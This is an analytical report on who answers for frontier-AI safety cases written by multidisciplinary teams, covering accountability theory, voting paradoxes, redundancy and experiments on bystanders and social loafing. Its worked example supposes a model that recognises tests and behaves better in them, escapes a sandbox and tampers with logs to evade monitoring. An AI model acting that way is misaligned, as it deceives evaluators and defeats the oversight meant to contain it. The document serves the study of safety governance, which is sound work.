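# Do multidisciplinary safety-case teams produce accountable safety judgements or diffuse responsibility?

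## What a safety case is and what it means to answer for one

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case. Writing a safety case takes expertise in model behavior, computer security and building systems to monitor the model, so a team has to do it. It is much less clear who answers for the team's conclusion if it is wrong.

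In a frontier training run, a developer trains one of its most capable models. In the reinforcement learning stage, the developer rewards the model for successful behaviour.

### The parts of the argument

The UK Ministry of Defence requires a safety case for the equipment it buys. The defence standard, which ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) reproduces for the ministry's project teams, specifies a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a specific application and environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments, and "defensible" implies that someone has to defend them.

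*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces safety cases to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had previously meant mostly following specific design rules. Critics objected that the rules gave a company little reason to assess the safety of its system as a whole. Under a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe, and a folder of test results or a checklist of good practice is not such an argument.

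Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and with which safeguards. The objective defines "safe enough". In their sketch for an AI system, the risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills a thousand or more people reaches one in ten million per year. The top-level claim is that the whole system meets the objective. The argument breaks this claim into narrower ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to bear on it.

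Evidence usually gives some reason to believe a claim without proving it. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt either the claim or the step from the evidence to the claim. Suppose a model passes the same honesty test a hundred times, and somebody then discovers that it can tell a test from real use. The hundred results are still accurate, but they now give little reason to believe the model is honest in real use.

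On Buhl and colleagues' account, reviewers therefore check that the evidence supports each narrower claim and that the narrower claims together imply the top-level one. A specialist can do the first check in her own field, but the second takes somebody who understands how the fields fit together, and it may come down to judgement. ASEMS ranks arguments that need expert testimony last, below deductive arguments and inductive ones that extrapolate from evidence. For frontier AI, where no method is generally accepted yet, it is hard to see how the second check could avoid relying on experts.

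### One training run, three teams

Take a reinforcement learning run on a new model. The top-level claim is that the run will cause no serious harm outside the developer's own computers. OpenAI's guidelines rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, so suppose that a different team judges each. (A sandbox, in what follows, is an isolated computing environment.)

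| Team | Its claim | Its evidence | A defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model rarely attempts anything outside its task | Tests and records from earlier training | The model recognises tests and behaves better in them |
| Containment | A model that tries to leave the sandbox fails | Staged attacks on the sandbox | The staged attackers were weaker than the new model |
| Monitoring | Somebody notices a breach in time to stop it | Detection rates on staged incidents | Real incidents look different from staged ones |

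Even if every team is right about its own row, the run may still be unsafe. No team is responsible for the claim that the three protections work together.

Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why this is a claim of its own. Say the behaviour team finds that the model tries to break out in 1 run in 100, the containment team finds that 1 attempt in 100 succeeds, and the monitoring team finds that it misses 1 incident in 100. Multiply these and an escape goes unnoticed in one run in a million. But the correct product is

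P(attempt) × P(escape, given an attempt) × P(missed, given an attempt and an escape)

and the monitoring team never measured the last factor. It measured how often it misses incidents in general. A model skilled enough to get out of the sandbox may well be skilled enough to tamper with the logs. If the monitors miss half of those cases, the answer becomes one run in 20,000, which is fifty times worse. Each team measured its own number correctly, and nobody had the job of asking whether the numbers could be multiplied.

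An interface is a point where one team's component or assumption depends on another team's, and it can be mundane. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. OpenAI then expected its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. On those targets, roughly an hour may pass before the teams pause the activity. Whether that is short enough depends on how far a model can get in that time, which is a question for the people who built the sandbox.

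The teams also depend on one another. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, OpenAI explained that it relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of the model's alignment. That seems sensible, but it means that a weak result from the behaviour team raises the standard the other two teams have to meet, and somebody has to tell them so. On the joint claim, OpenAI wrote that at each stage "we evaluate whether the combined protections are sufficient", without specifying which person does the evaluating. It added that an internal Safety Advisory Group may review such determinations and that a board committee may oversee them.

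Defence projects have an older version of the same difficulty, since a warship contains many systems with their own safety cases. ASEMS tells projects to integrate or reconcile these cases with the overall safety case, partly to show that someone has managed the interfaces.

### Doing the work, answering for it, being liable for it

"Responsible" can mean at least three things. An engineer who tests the sandbox is responsible in that she does the work. The head of research who approves the run is accountable, meaning he must explain the approval to someone who can question it and impose consequences. The company is legally liable when a court makes it pay. The head of research may have to answer for tests he never ran, and the company may pay damages without anyone inside it having to explain anything. Safety law adds the dutyholder, the organisation or person with the legal duty to keep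 an activity safe.

Signatures also differ in what they commit the signatory to. In ASEMS's terms, someone who "agrees" a safety case report accepts that it fairly represents the situation as far as they know. Someone who "endorses" it asserts that it meets policy and good practice. Only the person who "authorises" it accepts responsibility. A report may therefore carry a dozen signatures without anyone having accepted responsibility, if all twelve people merely agreed it. For any sign-off, meaning a recorded approval by a named person without which work may not proceed, it likewise matters what the person accepted by signing.

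The most useful definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. Writing about the European Union, Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a superior, a court, a parliament or even a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

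A developer that puts its safety case on a website has been transparent, but Bovens would call it accountable only if a particular forum examines the document and can question its writers. An explanation that the actor is free to withhold doesn't count either. He also agrees with those who say the actor must face possible consequences, though these can be as informal as a ruined reputation, and the forum may never need to impose them. In *Two Concepts of Accountability* he separates accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in officials, from accountability as a mechanism by which a forum can call them to account. A conscientious safety team can have the virtue even if no forum can call it to account.

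Accountability in this sense mostly concerns past conduct, as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also emphasises, but Bovens points out that people who expect to be questioned adjust what they do beforehand. For a safety case, this anticipation matters more than any later hearing, because the harm may be very large and the hearing comes too late to prevent it.

Three questions follow, and they apply to every arrangement in the rest of the report:

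1. Who could have said no?
2. Who must explain the decision, and to whom?
3. What follows for them if the judgement was wrong?

The question about saying no goes a little beyond Bovens, who treats a veto as one of the consequences available to a forum, which may block the actor's decision. Here a veto is one person's power to stop a decision that others would approve. It matters for the actor as well, because someone who has to explain a decision she could not stop is closer to a witness than to a decision-maker.

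In the three-team run, each team leader could have decent answers about her own row of the table, but so far there are none about the claim that the protections work in combination.

### Four positions

One camp would put all the specialists in a single team and let the team judge. They argue that each specialist knows different facts relevant to the joint claim, and that the surest way to learn that a model good at escaping is also good at tampering with logs is to have the containment and monitoring specialists argue about it. Buhl and colleagues list similar benefits of safety cases, which bring different sources of evidence into one assessment and give people who disagree a shared set of assumptions to debate. On this view, the main danger is dividing up the judgement, and who signs it matters less.

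Others think nobody on the same team is in charge of the conclusion. The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. Bovens cites the political theorist Dennis Thompson for the idea. He describes committees whose members inherit old practices, add a few of their own and leave before the results come in, so that an organisation's conduct is often a mix of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The worry is hard to dismiss because the problem can arise without anyone behaving badly. Each member can truthfully say that she did her part with care and relied on competent colleagues for the rest.

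An accountable owner is the one named person who must answer for a safety case's top-level claim. The hope is that someone who knows she will have to explain the whole argument will ask about the interfaces before she signs. British defence projects work roughly this way. Under the ASEMS guidance, the individual with delegated authority must weigh the cumulative effect of all the specialist advice and justify with evidence any decision not to follow independent advice. Ultimate ownership of the safety case stays with that role even when contractors change. Bovens cautions that calling the person at the top to account for everything is practical, but the blame may bear little relation to what that person did.

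Others think an owner and a team share the same flaw, because everyone involved wants the run to go ahead. They trust independent review, in which a safety case is examined by people who neither wrote it nor report to those who did. An outsider has not spent months on the argument and has no stake in the launch date. OpenAI took a step in this direction in November 2026, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they had less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. Outside review will always be weak in this respect, because outsiders depend on insiders for what they get to see.

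Much of this can be combined, with a mixed team writing the safety case, outsiders challenging it and one person deciding. Buhl and colleagues sketch something close to that for a developer's internal use, with a safety case team, a separate review team and "leadership" rather than a named decision-maker. OpenAI's September guidelines, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, give several senior leaders a veto and make the leaders in charge of the run accountable. The many-hands view is a prediction about all such arrangements, so if it is right, it applies to reviewers too. Review does not transfer responsibility either; under ASEMS, projects keep their safety responsibilities even when they take advice or comply with a regulator. The strong versions of these views do conflict. If only outsiders can judge a safety case, naming an insider does not solve the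 problem, and a reviewer who joins the team to understand the interfaces is no longer independent.

Several kinds of evidence bear on this dispute, and all have gaps. Theory can show what follows if people have certain motives and information, but not whether real teams fit those assumptions. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause, but usually with strangers who have little at stake and will never meet again. Studies of hospitals and auditors observe professionals doing their actual jobs, but it is hard to know what would have happened under another arrangement. The history of engineering organisations shows which arrangements people managed to run, though the successful ones also had other advantages. Accident inquiries, such as the one into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, can trace a single decision through an organisation in great detail, but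 investigators start from a failure and work with hindsight. Developers' rules are evidence of what a company intends, but the record of what companies have done is short and comes largely from the companies themselves. Even the value of safety cases is uncertain. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way and the nature of risk makes such evidence difficult to produce.

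## Arguments from theory about shared judgement

Because there is so little evidence on whether safety cases work, we can ask what reasoning alone can show. Philosophers have asked whether any one person can be blamed for a joint decision. Economists and game theorists have worked out how people with fairly ordinary motives behave when they vote on an argument, notice a fault that others have noticed too, or check work that somebody else will check again.

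### Many hands and their excuses

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) describes the problem of many hands in government. He argues that people usually respond to it by blaming whoever is in charge or by blaming everybody, and that both responses distort what responsibility means. The person in charge may have been unable to prevent the harm, while blaming everybody equally treats an engineer who hid a failed test as no more at fault than the colleague who took the minutes.

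Thompson prefers to assess each person's responsibility separately. He holds a person responsible for an outcome to the extent that their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The main task is then to decide which excuses to accept, and *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) reviews the common ones.

People in organisations can often truthfully say "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because they are replaceable. But if this excuses one person, it excuses each of the others by the same reasoning, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had nothing else been enough to produce the outcome. If three leaders vote 3–0 to start a training run under majority rule, each can point out that the run would have gone ahead 2–1 had she voted against it, but all three are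 still causes of it on this test. If each leader held a veto, the excuse would be false, since any one of them could have stopped the run.

Ignorance is no excuse if it was negligent. An executive who didn't foresee the exact mistake is still responsible if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because her staff had strong reasons to finish quickly. So a head of research who approves the three-team run can't excuse himself by saying that nobody told him the monitoring team had tested only staged incidents. Untested interfaces are a familiar kind of mistake, and he could have asked. People who say they had no choice usually had other options but disliked them. Thompson suggests that American regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but could still have insisted that the companies invest more in safety.

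This does much to identify people to hold responsible, but he concedes that it doesn't account for everything. Even after an inquiry has rejected every bad excuse and blamed each person for what she did, the individual faults may look small compared with an oil spill or a banking crisis.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996). She listed it as one of four barriers to accountability, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), Nissenbaum among them, later revisited. In the other three, people treat bugs as unavoidable, so no programmer has to answer for them; people blame the computer as though it were a moral actor; and companies own software without being liable for the damage it does. All four barriers also apply to AI safety cases. "No model is perfectly aligned" can serve as an excuse, as "all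 software has bugs" did, and it is easier to blame the machine when a model has found its own way out of a sandbox. If a forum accepts either excuse, naming an owner achieves little.

### Whether the group itself can answer

*The problem of many hands* (Oxford University Press), which deals with engineering projects, describes the leftover responsibility as a gap between the team's responsibility and that of its members.

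The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks an organised group can fill this gap itself. In "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007) he gives three conditions for holding any agent responsible. The agent must face a choice between better and worse options, be in a position to judge which is which, and have enough control to act on that judgement. A company can meet these conditions because, unlike a crowd at a bus stop, it has procedures for forming judgements and for changing course when those judgements change.

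Pettit's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly two hundred people. An official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts convicted nobody. If only individuals can be responsible, it seems that such a disaster may have many contributors but hardly anyone to blame. He also argues that if the law and public opinion never blame companies as such, people have an incentive to set up a company that does harm while keeping each member's share too small to punish.

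Pettit thinks that even when the company is blamed, its members still answer for what each of them did. But his argument for blaming the company matters most when the members did little wrong or could not have known better, and in those cases there may be a liable company and no accountable person. Bovens's forum can question only people. Thompson similarly argues that, whatever philosophers decide about the moral status of organisations, individual members bear the sanctions and individual officials have to respond to them.

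Likewise, the prospect of a company fine makes a run safer only if it changes what somebody does when she reviews the argument. Pettit may well be right about blame without telling us much about how to organise the approval.

### Three reviewers and one conclusion

Pettit's view that a group can hold its own judgement draws on a puzzle about voting. In an example, three reviewers assess a training run, which we assume for now is safe if and only if both containment and monitoring hold.

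| | Containment holds? | Monitoring holds? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer reasons consistently, yet majorities accept containment and monitoring while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts, where two of three judges may find that a contract was valid, two that the defendant breached it, and two that the defendant isn't liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call it a discursive dilemma because it can arise in any group that reasons its way to a conclusion.

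The team could follow a premise-driven rule, under which the reviewers vote on containment and on monitoring and accept whatever follows, so the run counts as safe. The same opinions would make the run count as unsafe under a conclusion-driven rule, where the reviewers vote only on the last column.

List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgements if it has to handle every combination of rational opinions, give each member equal weight and treat every proposition alike. With three reviewers, equal weight and equal treatment mean that only the number of votes for a proposition matters. The team must accept either a claim or its negation, and never both, so when the reviewers split two to one, either the two always win or the one always wins. If the two win, the team contradicts itself by accepting containment and accepting monitoring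 but denying that both hold. The proof must also cover the implausible rule under which the one wins, and there the team contradicts itself by rejecting containment and rejecting monitoring but accepting that both hold.

A premise-driven team can even approve a run that every reviewer thinks is unsafe. Suppose that safety also requires containment and monitoring to work in combination, the claim neglected in the three-team run, and that each of three reviewers doubts a different one of the three claims. Each reviewer therefore thinks the run is unsafe, but two of the three accept each claim, so the team approves it. List and Pettit give a similar example, in which the workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that the loss is bearable, but none of the workers would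 give up the money.

When the protections back each other up, so that the run is safe if *either* of them holds, the cautious rule is to vote on the premises rather than the conclusion. Suppose one reviewer trusts only containment, another trusts only monitoring and the third trusts neither. A majority rejects each protection, so a vote on the premises finds the run unsafe. A vote on the conclusion would pass it, because two of the three reviewers call the run safe.

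Accuracy does not settle which voting rule is better either. *Democracy and Argument* (Rabinowicz and Bovens, 2004) compares how often a committee reaches the truth by voting on the premises and by voting on the conclusion. (This is the philosopher Luc Bovens, not Mark Bovens, who defined accountability.) Voting on the premises is clearly better if the committee wants to be right for the right reasons, but voting on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable if it wants only the right answer.

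An invented example shows how this can happen. The run again needs both protections, each reviewer judges each protection correctly 80% of the time, and all judgements are independent. If containment holds and monitoring doesn't, a premise-driven team wrongly passes the run about 9% of the time and a conclusion-driven team about 7%. If both protections hold, the premise-driven team wrongly stops the run about 20% of the time and the conclusion-driven team about 30%. Choosing between the rules therefore means deciding how many safe runs to stop to catch a dangerous one, and expertise in sandboxes doesn't equip anyone to decide that.

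Discussion will often bring the members of a single integrated team to agreement, which is a good reason to put them in one room, but honest disagreement can survive it. List and Pettit allow for this by supposing that their workers vote after they have deliberated. People who favour integrated teams may reply that members should keep talking until they agree, but a team that must agree by a deadline also has some rule for settling disagreements, perhaps deferring to its most stubborn member.

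Reporting degrees of confidence helps but doesn't entirely remove the conflict. Suppose reviewer 1 gives each of the two protections a 90% chance of holding, reviewer 2 gives the first 90% and the second 50%, and reviewer 3 gives the reverse. If the team averages the confidence in each protection and then multiplies the averages, it gets 59% for "safe". If each reviewer multiplies her own figures and the team then averages the results, it gets 57%. With a threshold between 57% and 59%, the two methods would lead to opposite verdicts.

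Choosing the voting rule after seeing the votes amounts to choosing the answer, so the team needs to set the rule beforehand and make someone responsible for it. In his later work, Thompson would shift part of the responsibility from the outcome to the design of the organisation, by naming overseers who monitor its structure and change it or recommend changes. If they fail to do so, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many hands caused the disaster. A voting rule for safety cases is part of that structure, so an overseer could be responsible for it. In the case where all three reviewers thought the run unsafe, each can truthfully say she was against it, but the person who adopted and kept the premise-driven rule cannot use that defence.

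Alternatively, the team can give up equal weight and let one accountable owner decide. This avoids the theorem, but it lets her overrule two reviewers who may know more than she does. It also works only if she has real power. Thompson recounts that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a national commission proposed a director who would be personally responsible for coordinating American intelligence. The director never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job needed.

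### When everyone has noticed the same fault

Voting depends on people stating their doubts. When doing so has a downside for the speaker and only one person needs to speak for everybody to benefit, they face the volunteer's dilemma, a game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann named and analysed in 1985.

Suppose n people have noticed the same flaw in a safety case. If at least one of them speaks up, all of them get a benefit b. Speaking up has a drawback c for the speaker, smaller than b, such as an awkward meeting or a reputation for making a fuss. Each person decides without knowing what the others will do.

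Let q be the chance that any one person stays silent. Somebody who speaks gets b − c for certain. Somebody who stays silent gets b unless all the others are silent too, which is worth

b × (1 − q^(n−1))

on average. It can't be an equilibrium for everyone to speak, since each would then rather leave it to the others, or for everyone to stay silent, since each would then rather speak. If people all behave alike, they must therefore be indifferent between the two options. Setting the two payoffs equal gives q^(n−1) = c/b, and so the chance that all n people stay silent is

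q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

With a cost one fifth as large as the benefit, the formula gives these results:

| People who noticed | Chance that a given person stays silent | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |

Adding people makes it more likely that everyone stays silent, but most of the increase comes with the first few additions. However large the team grows, the chance never exceeds c/b, the burden of speaking up divided by its benefit, which is 20% here. Reducing that burden helps much more than shrinking the team. If it falls to a fiftieth of the benefit, ten people all stay silent only about 1.3% of the time.

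The derivation assumes that everyone has seen the flaw, that all of them face the same cost and benefit, that they don't discuss it first, that one person speaking up is enough, and that nobody does so out of conscience. A team with assigned duties breaks several of these assumptions. Its members talk to one another and, more importantly, aren't interchangeable. If monitoring is one person's job, she can expect some penalty for keeping quiet about a flaw in it, and if that penalty is larger than c, she does best to speak whatever the others do. Even without a penalty, the game has other equilibria in which one particular person speaks and everybody else relies on her, and the team can identify that person from the job descriptions.

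This is probably the best theoretical argument for an accountable owner, but it also implies that colleagues may stay silent about flaws the owner misses. Suppose she misses one flaw in ten. A colleague who notices a flaw, and expects everyone else to leave it to her, gains only 0.1b on average by speaking up and loses 0.2b. He therefore keeps quiet, and the flaw gets through 10% of the time, which is slightly better than the 13% for five people with no owner. If he lost less than 0.1b by speaking up, leaving everything to her would no longer be his best choice.

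A flaw at an interface may be nobody's job, however, as in the three-team run. The people who notice it are then back in Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma, with nobody assigned to speak up. The game also assumes that people have noticed the flaw, and that assumption can fail in a way that makes matters worse. In a multidisciplinary team, spotting the flaw may take facts from two specialists, neither of whom can see it alone. The game doesn't address that problem.

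### Three approvals instead of one

If one reviewer can miss a flaw, an obvious remedy is to require several approvals. In 1986, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared what they called hierarchies, where a project goes ahead only if every screener approves it, with polyarchies, where any one approval is enough. Hierarchies let through fewer bad projects but also reject more good ones.

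Suppose that each reviewer approves 90% of safe runs and 10% of unsafe ones, and that reviewers make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Unsafe runs passed | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 10% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two out of three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any one of three may approve | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring all three approvals gives each reviewer a veto, and OpenAI's guidelines also give several leaders a veto. Of these rules, requiring all three approvals is by far the best at catching unsafe runs, but it stops more than a quarter of the safe ones. A majority rule, by contrast, catches more unsafe runs than a single reviewer and stops fewer safe ones.

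The value of the vetoes depends on how common unsafe runs are and how much harm they do. If 5 runs in 100 are unsafe, moving from a majority rule to three vetoes catches about 0.14 more unsafe runs per 100 and stops about 23 more safe ones, or around 170 safe runs stopped for each additional unsafe run caught. Stopping that many safe runs could easily be justified if an unsafe run might kill thousands of people, especially as the developer can repair the safety case and apply again. It would be unreasonable if the worst outcome were brief embarrassment.

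The 0.1% figure assumes that reviewers are as careful in company as they are alone and that their mistakes are unrelated. The political scientist Scott Sagan challenged both assumptions in "The Problem of Redundancy Problem" (2004), where he explained why adding guards at nuclear sites might make the sites less secure. The guards may share a weakness, each may slacken because others are on duty, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

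If each of the three reviewers relaxes enough to miss 50% of unsafe cases, together they miss 12.5%, which is worse than one careful reviewer who misses 10%. They also have a reason to relax, because each reviewer's effort matters less when others are checking. If close reading cuts a reviewer's miss rate from 50% to 10%, a sole reviewer who reads closely lowers the chance that an unsafe run gets through by 40 percentage points. A reviewer who follows two careful colleagues lowers it by only 0.4 points, a hundredth as much. When every reviewer has a veto, she can no longer excuse a careless approval by saying that somebody else would have approved the run anyway, but she can say that somebody else would have caught the flaw.

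Still, three reviewers do worse than a single careful reviewer only if they slacken so much that each misses more than about 46% of unsafe cases. Even a small shared weakness can greatly raise their combined miss rate without any slackening. Suppose the same misleading test report fools all three reviewers in 5% of unsafe cases, and they otherwise err independently, so that each still misses 10% overall. Together they now miss about 5%, which is fifty times the 0.1% expected if all their errors were independent.

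People from different fields are less likely to share a blind spot, which is somewhat encouraging for multidisciplinary teams. But the team benefits only when its members examine the same claim. If the containment specialist approves containment and the monitoring specialist approves monitoring, the safety case carries several signatures even though only one person has reviewed each claim.

Outside reviewers should also bring different blind spots, but an outsider who relies on the developer's test report is as exposed to its errors as everyone else. Thompson wants overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, and admits that these aims conflict, because knowledge of an organisation comes largely from working in it and from friends who still do. He recommends adding people, provided that oversight is their only job. He would generally place them side by side, with rules about who prevails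 in a conflict, because overseers arranged in a hierarchy tend to duplicate each other's work and then need oversight themselves.

Sagan's worry about risk-taking is harder to quantify. If confidence in the reviewers leads a developer to propose three times as many unsafe runs, the reviewers have to cut the fraction they miss to a third of its previous level to keep the number of missed unsafe runs the same.

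### What would count against the models

The volunteer's dilemma predicts that as more people know about a flaw, each becomes less willing to speak and the chance that nobody speaks rises. These two predictions are easy to confuse, but an experiment could confirm the first and refute the second. If each member of a team of ten were no more likely to stay silent than the members of a team of five, who each do so 67% of the time, the flaw would go unmentioned in under 2% of cases and the larger team would be safer. Laboratory studies of diffusion of responsibility are therefore relevant to safety cases only if they measure whether *anybody* acted.

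A developer could test the predictions about reviewers on its own staff by planting known flaws in practice safety cases. It would tell some reviewers that they were the only check and others that two colleagues would review the case after them. If both groups caught equally many flaws, that would suggest that expecting later checks does little to make reviewers less careful. If reviewers' mistakes are independent, the rate at which they all miss a flaw should equal the product of their separate miss rates. A higher rate would suggest that they tend to miss the same flaws. Planting some flaws at interfaces would show whether having a named owner helps there or only inside the areas that job descriptions cover.

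The theorem behind the discursive dilemma proves that voting on the premises can give a different result from voting on the conclusion, but it does not show how often this happens. To find out, reviewers could record a judgement on every premise and on the conclusion before they meet. If the two voting rules nearly always agreed, it would hardly matter which one the team used or who had chosen it.

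Planted flaws are limited because they resemble mistakes that somebody has already thought of, and the flaw that leads to a catastrophe may not. No experiment can establish that a company deserves blame beyond what its members deserve, but researchers can test whether the threat of such blame makes anyone read a safety case more carefully. Pettit's argument about incentives depends on the answer.

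## Laboratory experiments on shared responsibility and shared knowledge

The best-known experiment on shared responsibility supports what the volunteer's dilemma predicts about each person, but offers little support for its prediction that larger groups are more likely to stay silent.

### Who reports an emergency

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) tested 72 students one at a time, each alone in a room. Each student believed she was talking over an intercom with one, two or five others about the problems of college life, but the other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. Later he began to stammer, begged for help and choked, and after about two minutes his microphone went dead. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not talk to any other listeners or find out whether someone had already gone for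 help.

| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported before the microphone went dead | Average time | Chance that at least one listener reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses a formula from Darley and Latané. If each of n listeners independently has a chance P of reporting the seizure, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − P)^n.

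A student was much less likely to report a seizure if she thought four others were listening. Darley and Latané attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less duty to act when others could act too. Five such listeners together would still have been about as likely as a single listener to get help before the microphone went dead, but they would have been slower. Darley and Latané estimate that after 45 seconds a lone listener had about a 50% chance of having reported the seizure, while a group of five had no chance. A minute's delay hardly matters in a review that takes weeks, but it can matter to a team with half an hour to decide whether an alert is false.

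These groups of five are hypothetical, since every student sat alone with a recording. Two of the three conditions had only 13 students each, so the true rates could also be quite different.

Asking a safety team whether sharing the work affects them would probably not help much. The students who thought others were listening told the researchers afterwards that this had not affected what they did. They also showed no sign of deferring to someone better qualified. In one version, the other listener claimed to have worked in a hospital emergency ward, and all five students who heard him reported the seizure, though five is a very small sample.

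Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined results from more than 7,700 people and confirmed that the presence of others makes a person less likely to help, but found a weaker effect in dangerous emergencies. *The Psychologist*, a British magazine, describes an earlier experiment of Fischer's in which participants saw a man turn violent towards a woman. When the man was skinny, 50% of the participants sitting alone went to help her, against 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and his co-authors think the effect is weaker in dangerous emergencies because people recognise them faster and more clearly.

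It is hard to say which of the two men a flawed safety case resembles. An escaped model could do far more harm than either, but a doubtful assumption halfway through a long document doesn't look like an emergency to the reader. In that respect, the reader's situation is closer to the one with the skinny man.

Psychologists also disagree about the cause of the bystander effect. Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) argue that the presence of other bystanders makes a person more distressed, and that some personalities react by freezing or avoiding the situation. If they are right, we can learn little from bystander studies about an engineer working at her desk, who is unlikely to be distressed.

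### Two people checking the same thing

Research on social loafing, the fall in individual effort when people pool their work, is closer to the engineer's situation. Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined 78 studies in 1993 and found a moderate effect across many kinds of task. They think people work harder at a shared task when they expect their effort to contribute to something they value. People loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual work, when they care little about the task, when a colleague is doing well, and when their contribution duplicates somebody else's. An engineer who cares a great deal about safety may still face the other three conditions when she gives the second approval to a colleague's section.

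Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin have studied loafing on tasks closer to safety work. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. An automatic system diagnosed the state of the plant 144 times, and participants could check each diagnosis against the raw data while doing two other jobs. Some believed that a partner was checking the same diagnoses and that only the pair's joint result would count.

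People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Together, two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If both partners had worked as hard as a solo checker and chosen independently which diagnoses to check, they would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore removed roughly half of what the second person would have added. The automation never failed in this experiment, so the researchers measured how often people checked, not how many failures they missed.

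Dietlind Cymek then let the automation fail in two further experiments, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People who expected only their pair to be evaluated found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and two partners together did no better than one person. Participants who had a partner but expected individual feedback checked about as carefully as people working alone, and their pairs did better than a single person. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel had tried the same remedy on 46 people in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), where it also reduced loafing.

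The loafing disappeared when *each* partner expected to hear how well she herself had done. If only an accountable owner answers for the safety case, the rest of the team may still behave like the partners who expected a joint result. The experiments are therefore better evidence for recording who checked which claim, and later telling each checker what she missed, than for appointing an owner. Giving that feedback is harder for a safety case than for a simulated plant, because the experimenters knew about every failure, while a developer may never learn which flaws its reviewers overlooked.

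Loafing doesn't always appear, however. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search noisy images for the letter E, a stand-in for reading mammograms. In the first experiment, with 60 people, some worked alone and others inspected the images first or second in a pair, without seeing their partner's findings. She found no loafing in either position. People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the roughly 64% expected if two people each find 40% independently. Pairs also raised nearly twice as many false alarms, although these were rare. In a safety review, the equivalent of a false alarm is stopping a safe run.

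In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks they believed a partner had made, but which Cymek had scripted to look like the work of a very reliable inspector. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while first inspectors, who knew somebody would see their work, spent 8.9 seconds. Neither group differed significantly from people working alone, who spent 7.6 seconds. When the marks stopped in the last quarter of the session, second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone.

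Cymek and Dietrich Manzey had earlier found substantial loafing among second inspectors who had other tasks to do and could see a reliable partner's results. Cymek suspects the extra workload explains the difference, but she notes that the studies differed in other ways. If she is right, the main concern is senior engineers who review safety cases in between other duties.

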